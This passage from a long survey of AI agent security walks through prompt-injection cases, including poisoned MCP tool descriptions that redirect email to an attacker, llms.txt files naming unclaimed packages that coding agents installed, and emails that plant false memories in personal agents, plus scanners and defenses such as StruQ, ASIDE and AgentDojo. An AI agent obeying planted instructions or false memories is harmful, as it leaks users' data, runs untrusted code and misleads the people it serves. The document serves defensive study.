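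In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted one with an email tool. This time the adding tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. When the user asked the agent to email somebody, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The malicious tool didn't have to run. Someone reading the log would have seen a call to the trusted email tool with only the recipient wrong.

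A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Package registries have a similar problem, because the author of a harmless package can later publish a harmful version.

Invariant Labs gives no success rates and names no victims. Part of the danger isn't specific to language models. If a malicious server runs on the user's own computer, installing it already means running its author's code, which could often steal files without using the model. Poisoned descriptions matter more when the server runs elsewhere, because it can then open the user's files or send email from the user's account only through the agent.

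The company recommends that clients show users the complete description and make clear which parts the model will see. It also recommends pinning, where the client stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved description and rejects any other version. Pinning reliably detects changes, but it can't detect a malicious first version, and someone has to review every legitimate update.

A third recommendation is to control the flow of data between servers. In the first test, a client could have refused to send a private file to the adding tool. The attack in the second test is harder to prevent this way, because all the tool descriptions share one prompt and the malicious server influenced the email without receiving any data. The client would need an independent reason to reject the recipient, such as a record of the address the user asked for. Invariant Labs sells software for controlling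 agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, though the problem is easy to see from the protocol's design.

### Instructions that name an unclaimed package

Websites have begun to publish guidance for agents too. In September 2024, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a website, with a title, a summary and a list of useful pages. Software companies also use it for setup instructions, including commands that install packages from public registries. A coding agent with command-line access can read these commands and run them.

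An installation command identifies a package by name. If nobody has registered that name, the first person to claim it decides what the command installs. The same applies when a command downloads a program from an expired web domain.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report on researchers who scanned 6,214 domains for such commands. The domains belonged to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

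Other reports of the work give different counts. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) mentions 227 installation commands. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which identifies the researchers' company as Pandex, reports 237 references. A file can contain several references, so these figures are compatible with 120 files. Tom's Hardware also gives a different total number of files, 8,565, so one of the two totals is presumably a misprint.

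The researchers then registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server and record which programs had started each installation. According to Tom's Hardware, the first machine contacted the server after four minutes. A response from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. The programs that started the installations included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

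This is good evidence that agents on corporate networks will install unclaimed packages, but weaker evidence of why they do. A record of programs can't show whether a person approved the command, and a human developer following the same page could have run it too. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told the press that agents treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

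The case also falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection. As Hertz explained in a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, the instruction can be harmless and written without malice by a real company. It becomes dangerous when somebody else claims the name it uses. A detector for malicious instructions would therefore find nothing. As with Hardy's compiler, the problem is referring to something by name alone.

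Companies can regularly check their own files and fix any mention of a package or domain that no longer belongs to the intended owner. A framework can restrict installation to packages on an allowlist or versions whose fingerprints the developer has already recorded, but this would interrupt a coding agent whenever a project needed something new. A sandbox without credentials would limit the damage from a bad package and still let the agent experiment.

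The researchers found one case in which someone had already claimed an abandoned name and published real malware, according to Tom's Hardware. This is actual abuse, but it gives little indication of how many agents installed the package.

Ordinary injections in llms.txt files seem to be rare. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files. A search for suspicious phrases put ten in the most serious category. Six of these proved to be false alarms when researchers read them, including pages that explained how language models work. The other four contained real injections, but technically skilled people had written them as jokes, tests or protests. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the site's own product.

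These are minimum figures, since a search for known phrases misses anything worded differently. The search also didn't check whether packages existed, so it couldn't have found the problem Pandex reported. Most llms.txt files may go unread. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the files received no requests. Files for software documentation are probably an exception, because coding agents have a reason to look there.

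Code that an agent examines can also contain planted instructions. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted open-source project for security problems. Text in the project caused the agents to run harmful commands on the user's machine. The institute concludes that no change to the models can solve this and advises against using agents in national security and critical infrastructure. One demonstration can't prove such a general claim about future models, but it strongly supports the narrower precaution of examining untrusted code on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

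### How a memory outlasts its source

In all of these cases, the planted text had to be in the prompt when the agent did harm. Long-term memory removes that requirement.

The model creates a memory by calling a tool to save a note or by editing a file, or the framework creates one by automatically summarizing a conversation. The framework stores the text in a file or database. In a later session, it loads the whole file into the prompt or searches for entries related to the new request. Some personal agents, such as OpenClaw, keep their memories as text files in the same folder as files that describe the user and the agent's standing instructions. The agent can edit these files, so text it reads in one session can change its instructions in later sessions.

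An attacker therefore has to succeed only once. The later prompt contains only a normal question and what looks like the agent's own note, so an investigator who examines that session will find no sign of an outsider. A security test that stops after the first session will record no harm.

Second-order SQL injection involves the same delay. A planted memory differs from the flaw in LangChain's saved data, CVE-2025-68664, because the stored text never becomes an object in the program. The framework saves and loads it correctly as text, and the model then treats it as instructions.

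In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed how planted instructions can persist in an assistant's memory. Their mock assistant read a planted text and saved part of it in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the saved note and began following the planted instructions again.

A false memory can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text recommends a certain company for urgent travel changes. The assistant saves this as a fact about how the user's organization handles travel. When the user's flight is canceled a month later, the assistant gives them that company's name. A filter that looked for commands would miss this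 memory because it contains only a recommendation, which is the kind of thing a travel assistant ought to remember.

### One email and a later question

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested this kind of attack from the first email to its later effect. Earlier tests had often started with a memory that the researchers had already altered, so they did not show whether an outsider could get the false entry into memory.

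They wrote 108 test cases in five categories of risk. Each had a false fact or preference for the agent to remember and a question for a later session. The agent processed a real inbox containing ordinary emails and one from the attacker. The attack succeeded only if it met all of these conditions:

- The agent stored the false memory.
- Its reply to the user didn't reveal this or otherwise arouse suspicion.
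- The memory influenced the agent's behavior in the later session as the attacker intended.

The attacker could send only one email and got no response to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a separate language model to write the emails, using their own imitation of a personal agent for practice. They tested the complete attack on 56 cases kept out of the training. It succeeded in 49 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

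The attack also worked on two other personal agents and on a memory system that uses a database instead of files. It still worked against the defenses the researchers tried, including filters on incoming text and changes to the model and the surrounding system. Seven other attack methods, some handwritten and some automated, did not reliably achieve the same result.

The high rates measure what a well-prepared attacker could do. Those other methods were weak, so a stranger with a simple handwritten email would probably have done worse. Developers have also released newer models since then. The study assumes that users don't watch the agent's tool calls or inspect its memory files, which seems realistic for most people but not for a careful administrator.

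Another study from the same month, *Bad Memory* (2026), found that whether an attack succeeded and how long its effects lasted varied widely with the system, the model and the attacker's goal, so the rates for OpenClaw shouldn't be read as typical of all agents with memory.

There is less evidence of memory poisoning outside research settings. According to the website Automation Switch, Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026. These figures don't show how many of the attempts changed an assistant's memory or affected its later advice.

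### Keeping track of who supplied a memory

The secrecy in Zhang and colleagues' tests depended on the user seeing only the model's reply. Framework code can compare the memory before and after each run and show the user every change, in a notice that the model can't edit or leave out. An agent that runs for weeks may produce too many notices to read, so it would make sense to show only changes from sessions in which the agent read outside content.

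The framework can also store each memory's source with its text. A model may summarize an email in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own conclusion. Denning's model implies that anything the agent writes while a stranger's email is in the prompt should count as untrusted, even if the agent chose the words. The framework could keep such notes out of the files that hold standing instructions and load them later as tool results.

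This rule would mark almost everything an email assistant learns as untrusted, including true, useful facts such as a colleague's new phone number. *Bad Memory* therefore calls for defenses that protect memory updates "without removing useful agent adaptation". As a compromise, the program could ask the user to confirm only notes that would change a standing instruction, a payment detail or a preferred supplier. If the agent is working in the background, the program can hold such a note until the user returns.

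A source label on the stored fact would let the travel assistant mention that its recommendation came from a document it read a month earlier, and the stranded passenger could check with the employer before calling. The label could not establish whether the fact is true.

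## Surveys of known vulnerabilities and automated searches for new ones

The flaws described so far were found one at a time, so they give little idea of how common such flaws are. A simple database search can't show this either, because vulnerability records don't indicate whether an attack needs a language model. Someone has to read each record and work out how the attack would proceed.

### Forty-one flaws in 2,888 records

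Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LiLCVE, for "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities. They started with the 230 open-source projects on Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers to report flaws in AI software. They then searched three public databases for flaws in those projects and had 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five security researchers labeled every record independently and discussed their disagreements.

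The researchers judged 2,772 records to be unrelated to language models. Another 75 concerned software that works with language models, but an attacker could exploit those flaws without any output from a model. For example, some programs run code hidden in a malicious model file as soon as they load it. Only 41 cases, or 1.4% of the records, required a model. The researchers excluded unclear cases from this group, so the true number may be higher. In an older dataset of 1,229 flaws, only 11 required a model.

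The 41 flaws fall into five categories, according to what the program did with the model's output:

| What the program did with the model's output | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it as code or as an expression | 20 | LangChain's calculator |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex's SQL queries |
| Let it choose a tool or a tool's arguments | 7 | The Markdown converter's file path |
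| Displayed it as HTML or other active content | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT's chat window |
| Parsed it or used it to select a handler | 3 | vLLM's tool-call parser |

About two thirds of them belong to old types of weakness, namely code injection, SQL injection, command injection and a general injection category.

### Who was looking, and where

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how far this exceeds the share in other groups, so the 51.2% figure is safer to use.

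Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the flaws let an attacker run code, and such flaws get high severity scores. Huntr's rewards may also have had an effect, because people who look for flaws for money have good reason to choose projects that pay and flaws that are easy to demonstrate. They can clearly demonstrate that a flaw lets them run code by starting a calculator program on someone's server. A flaw that makes an agent give slightly worse travel advice is harder to prove and may never be recorded.

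Shifat and colleagues instead searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. Only about 20% had a critical rating. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and deserialization of untrusted data, with 22 each. Like Ma and colleagues, they found familiar programming mistakes and no evidence of a new class of weakness specific to language models.

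They then read a random sample of 100 advisories about packages that implement language model functions or often support them. Two researchers labeled each one using a list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. An advisory could have several labels. Prompt injection applied to 18, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions, applied to 20. Ten had both. The most common label was supply chain risk, which applied to 44.

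The 18% for prompt injection and the 1.4% in LiLCVE are compatible because the studies used different samples and criteria. Ma and colleagues began with every recorded flaw in 230 projects, many of which had nothing to do with language models, and required proof that an attack needed a model. Shifat and colleagues sampled only flaws in language model software and applied a broader label.

Both percentages describe reported flaws, so they can't show what share of agents is vulnerable. Both studies also cover only open-source software, so neither would include a flaw in a company's own service, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

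Most reported flaws get a fix. About 80% of the GitHub advisories had one when Shifat and colleagues collected them. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025) covers a separate set of 221 flaws, of which Ma and colleagues count 159 (72%) as patched. But an advisory lists a fix as soon as the developers release it, whether or not it works, and the first fixes for LangChain's PALChain and Langroid's table agent both failed.

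### Repairs that solve half the problem

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could repair the flaws in LiLCVE. They combined five coding agents with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to make 20 configurations. Each attempt began with a description of the flaw that omitted any information about the official fix. To succeed, a repair had to block every attack in a set of security tests and leave the software's normal functions working.

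On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that required a model and 36.6% of the 75 that didn't. Two of the agents could handle only Python projects, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws that required a model. The best configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, did about equally well on both groups, repairing 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%).

Other differences between the two groups account for part of the gap. The odds of a successful repair were about 40% lower for flaws that required a model when the researchers adjusted for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, and 22% lower when they adjusted for all the factors together. The official fixes for these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others.

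The type of flaw mattered more. Across all 20 configurations, the agents succeeded in 55% of attempts on parsing flaws and 34% on code execution, but only 12% on database queries, 10% on tool actions and 8% on displayed content. There were only three parsing flaws and four display flaws, so those two rates are rough. The order still makes sense, because a call to eval is easy to find and often easy to replace, while a repair to a tool has to block harmful arguments and keep accepting useful ones.

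In 38% of the 571 failed attempts, the repaired software worked normally but was still open to at least one attack. In another 21%, the repair stopped the attacks but broke something users needed.

The security tests fed the program fixed harmful outputs based on published attacks instead of using a live model, which might respond differently each time. This is a sensible way to test a sink, which should be safe whatever the model writes. However, it can't show how often an attacker could get a model to produce such an output, and a repair that only adds a warning to the prompt would not improve the results.

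These models are all at least several months old, and newer ones would probably repair more of the flaws. The models' mistakes are more informative than their success rates, because human developers have made the same mistakes.

### A column named "attach"

One of the flaws, CVE-2024-12911, was in LlamaIndex, a framework that lets people ask questions about documents and databases. LlamaIndex passed SQL written by a model straight to the database. SQLite, a database engine that keeps each database in a file, has a command, ATTACH, that opens another database file and creates it if it doesn't exist. When LlamaIndex was used with SQLite, a malicious prompt could therefore create files on the machine as well as read and change records.

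One coding agent tried to fix this by searching each query for dangerous keywords, but the filter also rejected harmless queries that used a word like "attach" as a name. A company's email table might well have a column called "attach", and employees could no longer have asked about it.

LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application supplies. While preparing a query, SQLite calls this function for each action the query would perform, such as reading a column or attaching a file, and the function allows or denies the action. The developers' version allows ordinary reads and denies attaching files.

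The keyword filter acts as a second, very crude SQL parser that can't distinguish a command from a column name. The authorizer gets its information from the same parser that SQLite uses to run the query, so both interpret the query the same way. Developers can also go through SQLite's fixed set of actions one by one, which nobody could do for every harmful query a model might write.

The coding agent's repair to ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat application, failed in the opposite way. The application displayed HTML from the model without cleaning it, so a stranger's script could run in a user's browser. The agent cleaned messages at one point in the program but missed another route to the screen. The official fix covered every route by cleaning everything at the point of display.

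### Following text through a model

Surveys can count only reported flaws. To find new ones, researchers often use taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. The analysis marks a value as tainted at its source, along with anything the program computes from it. It removes the mark if the value passes a suitable check, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink. This is information-flow control with two classes of data, but researchers use it to look for mistakes in code instead of blocking flows as they happen.

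The difficulty in an agent is the model, because there is no code between the prompt and the reply for an analyzer to follow.

If the analyzer assumed that the reply is clean, it would miss every flaw in LiLCVE. If it assumed instead that tainted text in the prompt taints the whole reply, it would raise an alarm whenever an agent read an email and used a tool, as email agents are meant to do. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, consider the second approach inadequate because it disrupts legitimate flows and still misses real problems.

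Another option is to treat the model's output as the source. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 open-source projects, and developers have confirmed seven of the flaws it found and fixed five. The method matches Microsoft's advice to treat any tool argument that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. What lies between the source and the sink is then ordinary code, which an analyzer can read.

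Even that code can be hard to follow. Agents often choose their tools like this:

```
reply = model(prompt)
tool = TOOLS[reply["tool"]]
tool.run(reply["argument"])
```

The last line might run a calculator or delete a file, depending on a name the model supplies at runtime. A static analyzer has to consider every tool in the list, or it may fail to trace the call at all.

LLMSmith, a 2024 program, was an early attempt at this kind of search. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems, describes it as a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. It looked for chains of function calls leading from a framework's public functions to one that could execute code. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports early results of 13 flaws in six frameworks. The researchers behind LLMSmith also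 tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable.

An attacker may not be able to use a chain, because a check along the way may stop the harmful value or the program may never call the functions in that order. LLMSmith therefore raised many false alarms. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own tool, AgentFuzz, on applications they had chosen. AgentFuzz's precision, the share of its alarms that turned out to be real, was 100%. This was 33 times LLMSmith's precision, which must therefore have been about 3%.

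### Running the agent to test an alarm

AgentFuzz checks each suspected flaw by trying to trigger it. It is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many generated inputs to find failures. Ordinary fuzzers make random changes to files or numbers, which would be useless here because an agent's input has to be an intelligible request.

AgentFuzz first finds chains of calls that lead to known sinks. A language model then reads the names of the functions in each chain and writes a request that might make the agent use them. For a chain that contains a document search, for example, it writes a request to search documents. AgentFuzz runs the agent, measures how close each request came to the sink, and revises the most promising ones. It reports a flaw only when a test value has triggered the sink.

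Liu and colleagues tested their automated search tool on 20 popular agent applications with web interfaces. It found 34 previously unknown, exploitable flaws in 14 of the applications. Existing methods had missed 24 of these flaws. By publication, 23 of the 34 had CVE identifiers.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) applies a similar method to servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. It uses taint analysis to follow a tool's arguments to a sink and identify which tool contains the flaw. It then sends requests to an agent connected to the server, revising them until the agent calls that tool with a harmful argument or the search runs out of attempts. It counts a flaw only if the harmful action has a visible effect.

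VIPER-MCP searched 39,884 open-source server projects and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE identifiers so far. More than one server in several hundred may be vulnerable, because the search covered only three types of flaw (command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery) and counted only new flaws that it managed to trigger.

Sun and colleagues also measured its errors on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged safe. They compared it with two existing scanners:

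| Scanner | How it works | False alarms among 130 safe servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Reads the code, then runs an agent | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probes the running server without reading its code | 56 | 83 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Reads tool descriptions and server information | 32 | 95 |

The comparison favors VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%, which is still far better than the other two scanners did overall. Its lack of false alarms is less surprising, since VIPER-MCP, like AgentFuzz, reports a flaw only after confirming that it can be exploited.

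The other scanners' mistakes show how little a tool's description reveals about its safety. Cisco's scanner flagged safe tools that had powerful functions and missed harmless-sounding tools with unsafe code.

A tester who stops after one failed attack could also wrongly conclude that a tool is safe. In two cases that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the model at first replaced a suspicious argument with a normal-looking one, but the attacks succeeded after several revisions. The model's tendency to replace suspicious arguments was therefore not a dependable defense.

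These searches need a model that will write attacks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write and judge the test requests, it usually refused, and the search triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, the search triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of them.

### Flaws spread over several tools

A value can also pass through several tools before it does harm. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent might search the web, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent run a stranger's code. Testing the download tool alone would not reveal this problem.

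Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in *ChainFuzzer*. Their program first identifies tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous function. It then works backward to find other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record, and writes a request that should lead the agent through the whole chain. If the agent does something else, the program compares the agent's steps with the intended ones and corrects the request, repeating this until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. Finally, the program inserts a harmful test value and checks what the last tool does.

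The program ChainFuzzer tested 20 agent applications, which had 998 tools in total, and reported 365 flaws across all but one of them. Of those flaws, 302 required more than one tool. A version of ChainFuzzer that couldn't trace chains of tools found only 63 flaws, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them.

The researchers checked a sample of 200 chains by hand and found that 183 (91.5%) were correct. This shows that data can pass from tool to tool in most of the chains, but it doesn't measure how many of the 365 flaws are false alarms.

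In 225 cases, the harmful value came from the user, and in the other 140 it came from content that the agent read. An attack by the user is serious on a company's shared server but matters much less on the user's own computer, where they could usually run the same command without an agent.

### When a dangerous function becomes a flaw

ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP also define a flaw differently. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, because running a command is then the expected behavior. But in Wu and colleagues' example of the downloaded patch, the last tool exists to run files. The 365 flaws that ChainFuzzer reported in 20 applications are therefore not comparable with the 106 that VIPER-MCP reported in almost 40,000 projects.

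In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) used a program called AgentSecGraph to scan 67 agent projects. It found 23,866 operations that could be dangerous, such as running a command or writing a file. The program found evidence that an outside value could reach 41% of these operations, and it found a possible check against this for 13%.

These figures don't mean that the rest were unprotected or that thousands of them were vulnerable. For example, three tools might contain the same call to a command shell. One passes the model's argument to the shell unchanged, another replaces it with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands on an allowlist. A search for dangerous functions would flag all three, although only the first has an obvious problem.

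Cui reproduced 22 behaviors in 13 of the projects under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting further investigation, and the other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. Cui selected these cases rather than drawing them at random, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are unsafe. They do show why a long list of dangerous functions is weak evidence about an agent's security.

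A search that relies on a list of sinks can also miss flaws, for the same reason that blocklists do. All ten servers that VIPER-MCP missed had flaws, such as SQL injection, outside its three categories. A general list would also omit a function specific to one company, such as one that issues refunds. AgentSecGraph adds context to each operation, but it still starts with a predefined set of operations.

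### Harm through tools that work correctly

Some harmful combinations of tools contain no recognizable programming error. In an example from Santra and colleagues, one tool fetches news and stores its access key in memory that the agent's tools share. A second tool backs up the user's preferences by sending everything in that memory to another service. Each tool does its job, but the second sends the news service's key to a company that doesn't need it.

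Their program, ACaM, finds such cases by mapping what each tool can read, store and send. It takes this information from the code because a tool's description may be wrong or incomplete. A language model helps interpret the code, but its output can't override facts established by static analysis. In 43 agents, ACaM found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed. They built working attacks for ten of the more serious findings.

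ACaM can recognize an access key as secret from its name or from where the program got it. Many other harmful acts have no such identifying feature. In Invariant Labs' email test, for example, the trusted tool worked correctly and only the recipient was wrong. A taint analyzer could report that the recipient came from untrusted text, but it would also have to do so when a user asks an agent to answer a stranger's email. The two cases differ in what the user asked for, which isn't in the source code.

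## Experiments on whether a model can keep instructions and data apart

A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and values differently. In his December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C argues that a language model has no such division. It only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, whether those tokens come from the developer's rules or a stranger's email.

Researchers are trying to detect injections, to train models to prioritize instructions over data, and to mark the data in the prompt. David C thinks all of these approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could have fixed the problem in Hardy's compiler, but he sees no such fix for the model, so he advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.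 A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He presents this as likely but doesn't claim to have proved it. His argument also depends partly on how people have built models so far, and several research groups have tried to add the missing distinction between instructions and data.

### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, began by defining what such a model would have to do. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. They then take a third text x, called a probe, which reads like a small task of its own, and compare the replies when x is part of the data with the replies when x is part of the instruction:

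sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. If a model joins its two inputs into one text, the position of the probe makes no difference and the score is zero. The score is high if the model carries out the probe when it appears in the instruction but only processes it when it appears in the data.

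Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible replies and companies often keep the probabilities private. The researchers therefore gave each probe a "witness", a word that will almost certainly appear if the model carries out the probe and almost certainly won't otherwise. In one example, the model has to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and a probe inside the text asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text.

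The practical score is the share of cases in which the witness disappears when the probe moves to the data, counting only cases where the witness appears when the probe is an instruction. A separate utility score is the share of all cases in which the model carries out the probe when it is an instruction.

The researchers wrote 9,160 test cases with GPT-4's help and tried them on nine models, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, a very small model that often failed to answer the probe whether it appeared in the instruction or the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a model family, the larger or newer model usually scored worse, perhaps because it was better at doing two tasks at once.

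These first results are a little unfair to the models, because developers train chat models to answer requests in the user's message. Answering the question about crows was partly what the models were supposed to do. The researchers acknowledge this and tested three ways of making the distinction between instructions and data clearer. The table gives average scores for the seven models that they could also retrain.

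| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 68% |
| A prompt that explains which part is data | 53% | 62% |
| Up to 20 extra tokens chosen by an optimization program | 45% | 70% |
| Further training to ignore probes in data | 96% | 50% |

Training almost solved the problem by this measure but made the models less useful. Llama-2 7B reached 93.3% separation, but its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. It became less likely to answer simple questions, even from someone entitled to ask them.

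GPT-4, which the researchers couldn't retrain, did much better with just a clearer prompt. Its separation rose to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. It may have had an advantage because it helped write the test. Even with the clearer prompt, it still carried out hundreds of probes that it was instructed to treat as data.

Su and Wassermann's definition of SQL injection applies to each query individually, and their proof covers every possible input. A separation score is an average over probes that researchers chose, none of them designed to fool the model. An attacker needs only one input that works and can search for it. A high score also doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that ignored its data completely would score perfectly but couldn't summarize an email.

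### StruQ: reserved markers and matching training

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) propose that applications pass a model its instruction and its data separately, in what they call a structured query. They recall that telephone networks once sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. A tone of 2,600 hertz told the network that the caller had hung up, and people discovered that they could make free calls by playing that tone into the phone. The phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

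StruQ consists of a program that prepares the input and a model trained to read it. The program works as follows:

1. It receives the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as two inputs.
2. It deletes anything in the data that matches one of its delimiters, the markers that show where each part begins. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to delete, because removing one delimiter can bring together the two halves of another.
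3. It joins the parts, with delimiters made of reserved tokens that the untrusted data can't produce.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Half of the training examples were ordinary ones, with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. In a quarter, the researchers added another instruction to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they added a fake answer and then another instruction, so the data looked like it contained a finished exchange and the start of a new one. Examples without any data stayed unchanged. The correct answer always responded only to the original instruction. The model therefore learned to follow instructions in one position only, whereas ordinary training teaches it to follow them anywhere.

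The tests used 208 tasks and two models, Llama and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. In most tests, the injected text was an instruction to print a particular word.

| Type of attack | Llama before | Llama with StruQ | Mistral before | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attack written by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
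| Attack optimized with the model's internal values | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ barely changed the quality of the models' answers. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to those of an older reference model 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% without StruQ to 78.7% with it.

The remaining failures are informative because the model often obeyed the attacker's text even though the delimiters kept it inside the part marked as data. The attack in the last row requires access to the model's internals, which a stranger attacking a company's private model wouldn't have. The attack in the middle row needs no such access and used injections tailored to the task, while StruQ's training had included only generic ones.

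Companies have since extended this kind of training to several levels of authority, but Edelman and colleagues found that models still rely on writing style as well as markers.

### ASIDE: a mark on every token

A delimiter marks only where the data begins and ends. The word "send" in the middle of a long email enters the model in exactly the same form as it would in the user's request, so the model has to infer from context whether the word is part of the data or the request. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a word a different form when it appears in data than when it appears in an instruction.

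A model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that the model learned during training. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone. For a data token, it divides the list into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Rotating a pair of embedding values such as (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). Rotation preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so two data tokens with similar meanings remain similar. It also adds no new values for the model to learn. The application selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, and nothing the sender writes can change that selection.

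The researchers added this step to six existing models and then trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples without attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to unmodified models, with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 (Mistral 7B) percentage points. Usefulness stayed about the same on most measures, although Mistral carried out fewer of the legitimate probes.

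Resistance to injection improved less evenly. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect attacks hidden in ordinary text, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on a version of StruQ's tests. On the StruQ version, Llama 2 7B's rate barely changed (44.3% to 43.7%), while Mistral's fell from 33.4% to 9.6%. These models had received no safety training, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about commercial products.

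Zverev and colleagues also checked that the rotation was responsible. They took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, as if it were an instruction. The model then followed the injected text almost twice as often.

ASIDE weakens part of David C's argument by showing that a model can have a built-in distinction between instructions and data, from its first layer, that no sender can forge. But the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as everything else, and training still determines how much they affect the reply. A database can store a password without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email to summarize it, so the email's content must affect the reply somehow.

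Only someone who controls a model's weights can add ASIDE, and the researchers tested it on single exchanges, where it is clear which part is the instruction. But an agent may summarize an email in one round and make plans from that summary in the next. Denning's rule would imply that the summary is data, but someone has to decide whether to treat it that way.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

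Whether a model prints a forbidden word is a poor test of whether an attacker could make an agent send away someone's money. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use tools over several steps in a simulated office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text is in something the agent will read while doing the task.

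Each task meets every attacker goal from the same environment, which gives the number of security cases:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

Ordinary code decides the results, for example by checking where the money went. A model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

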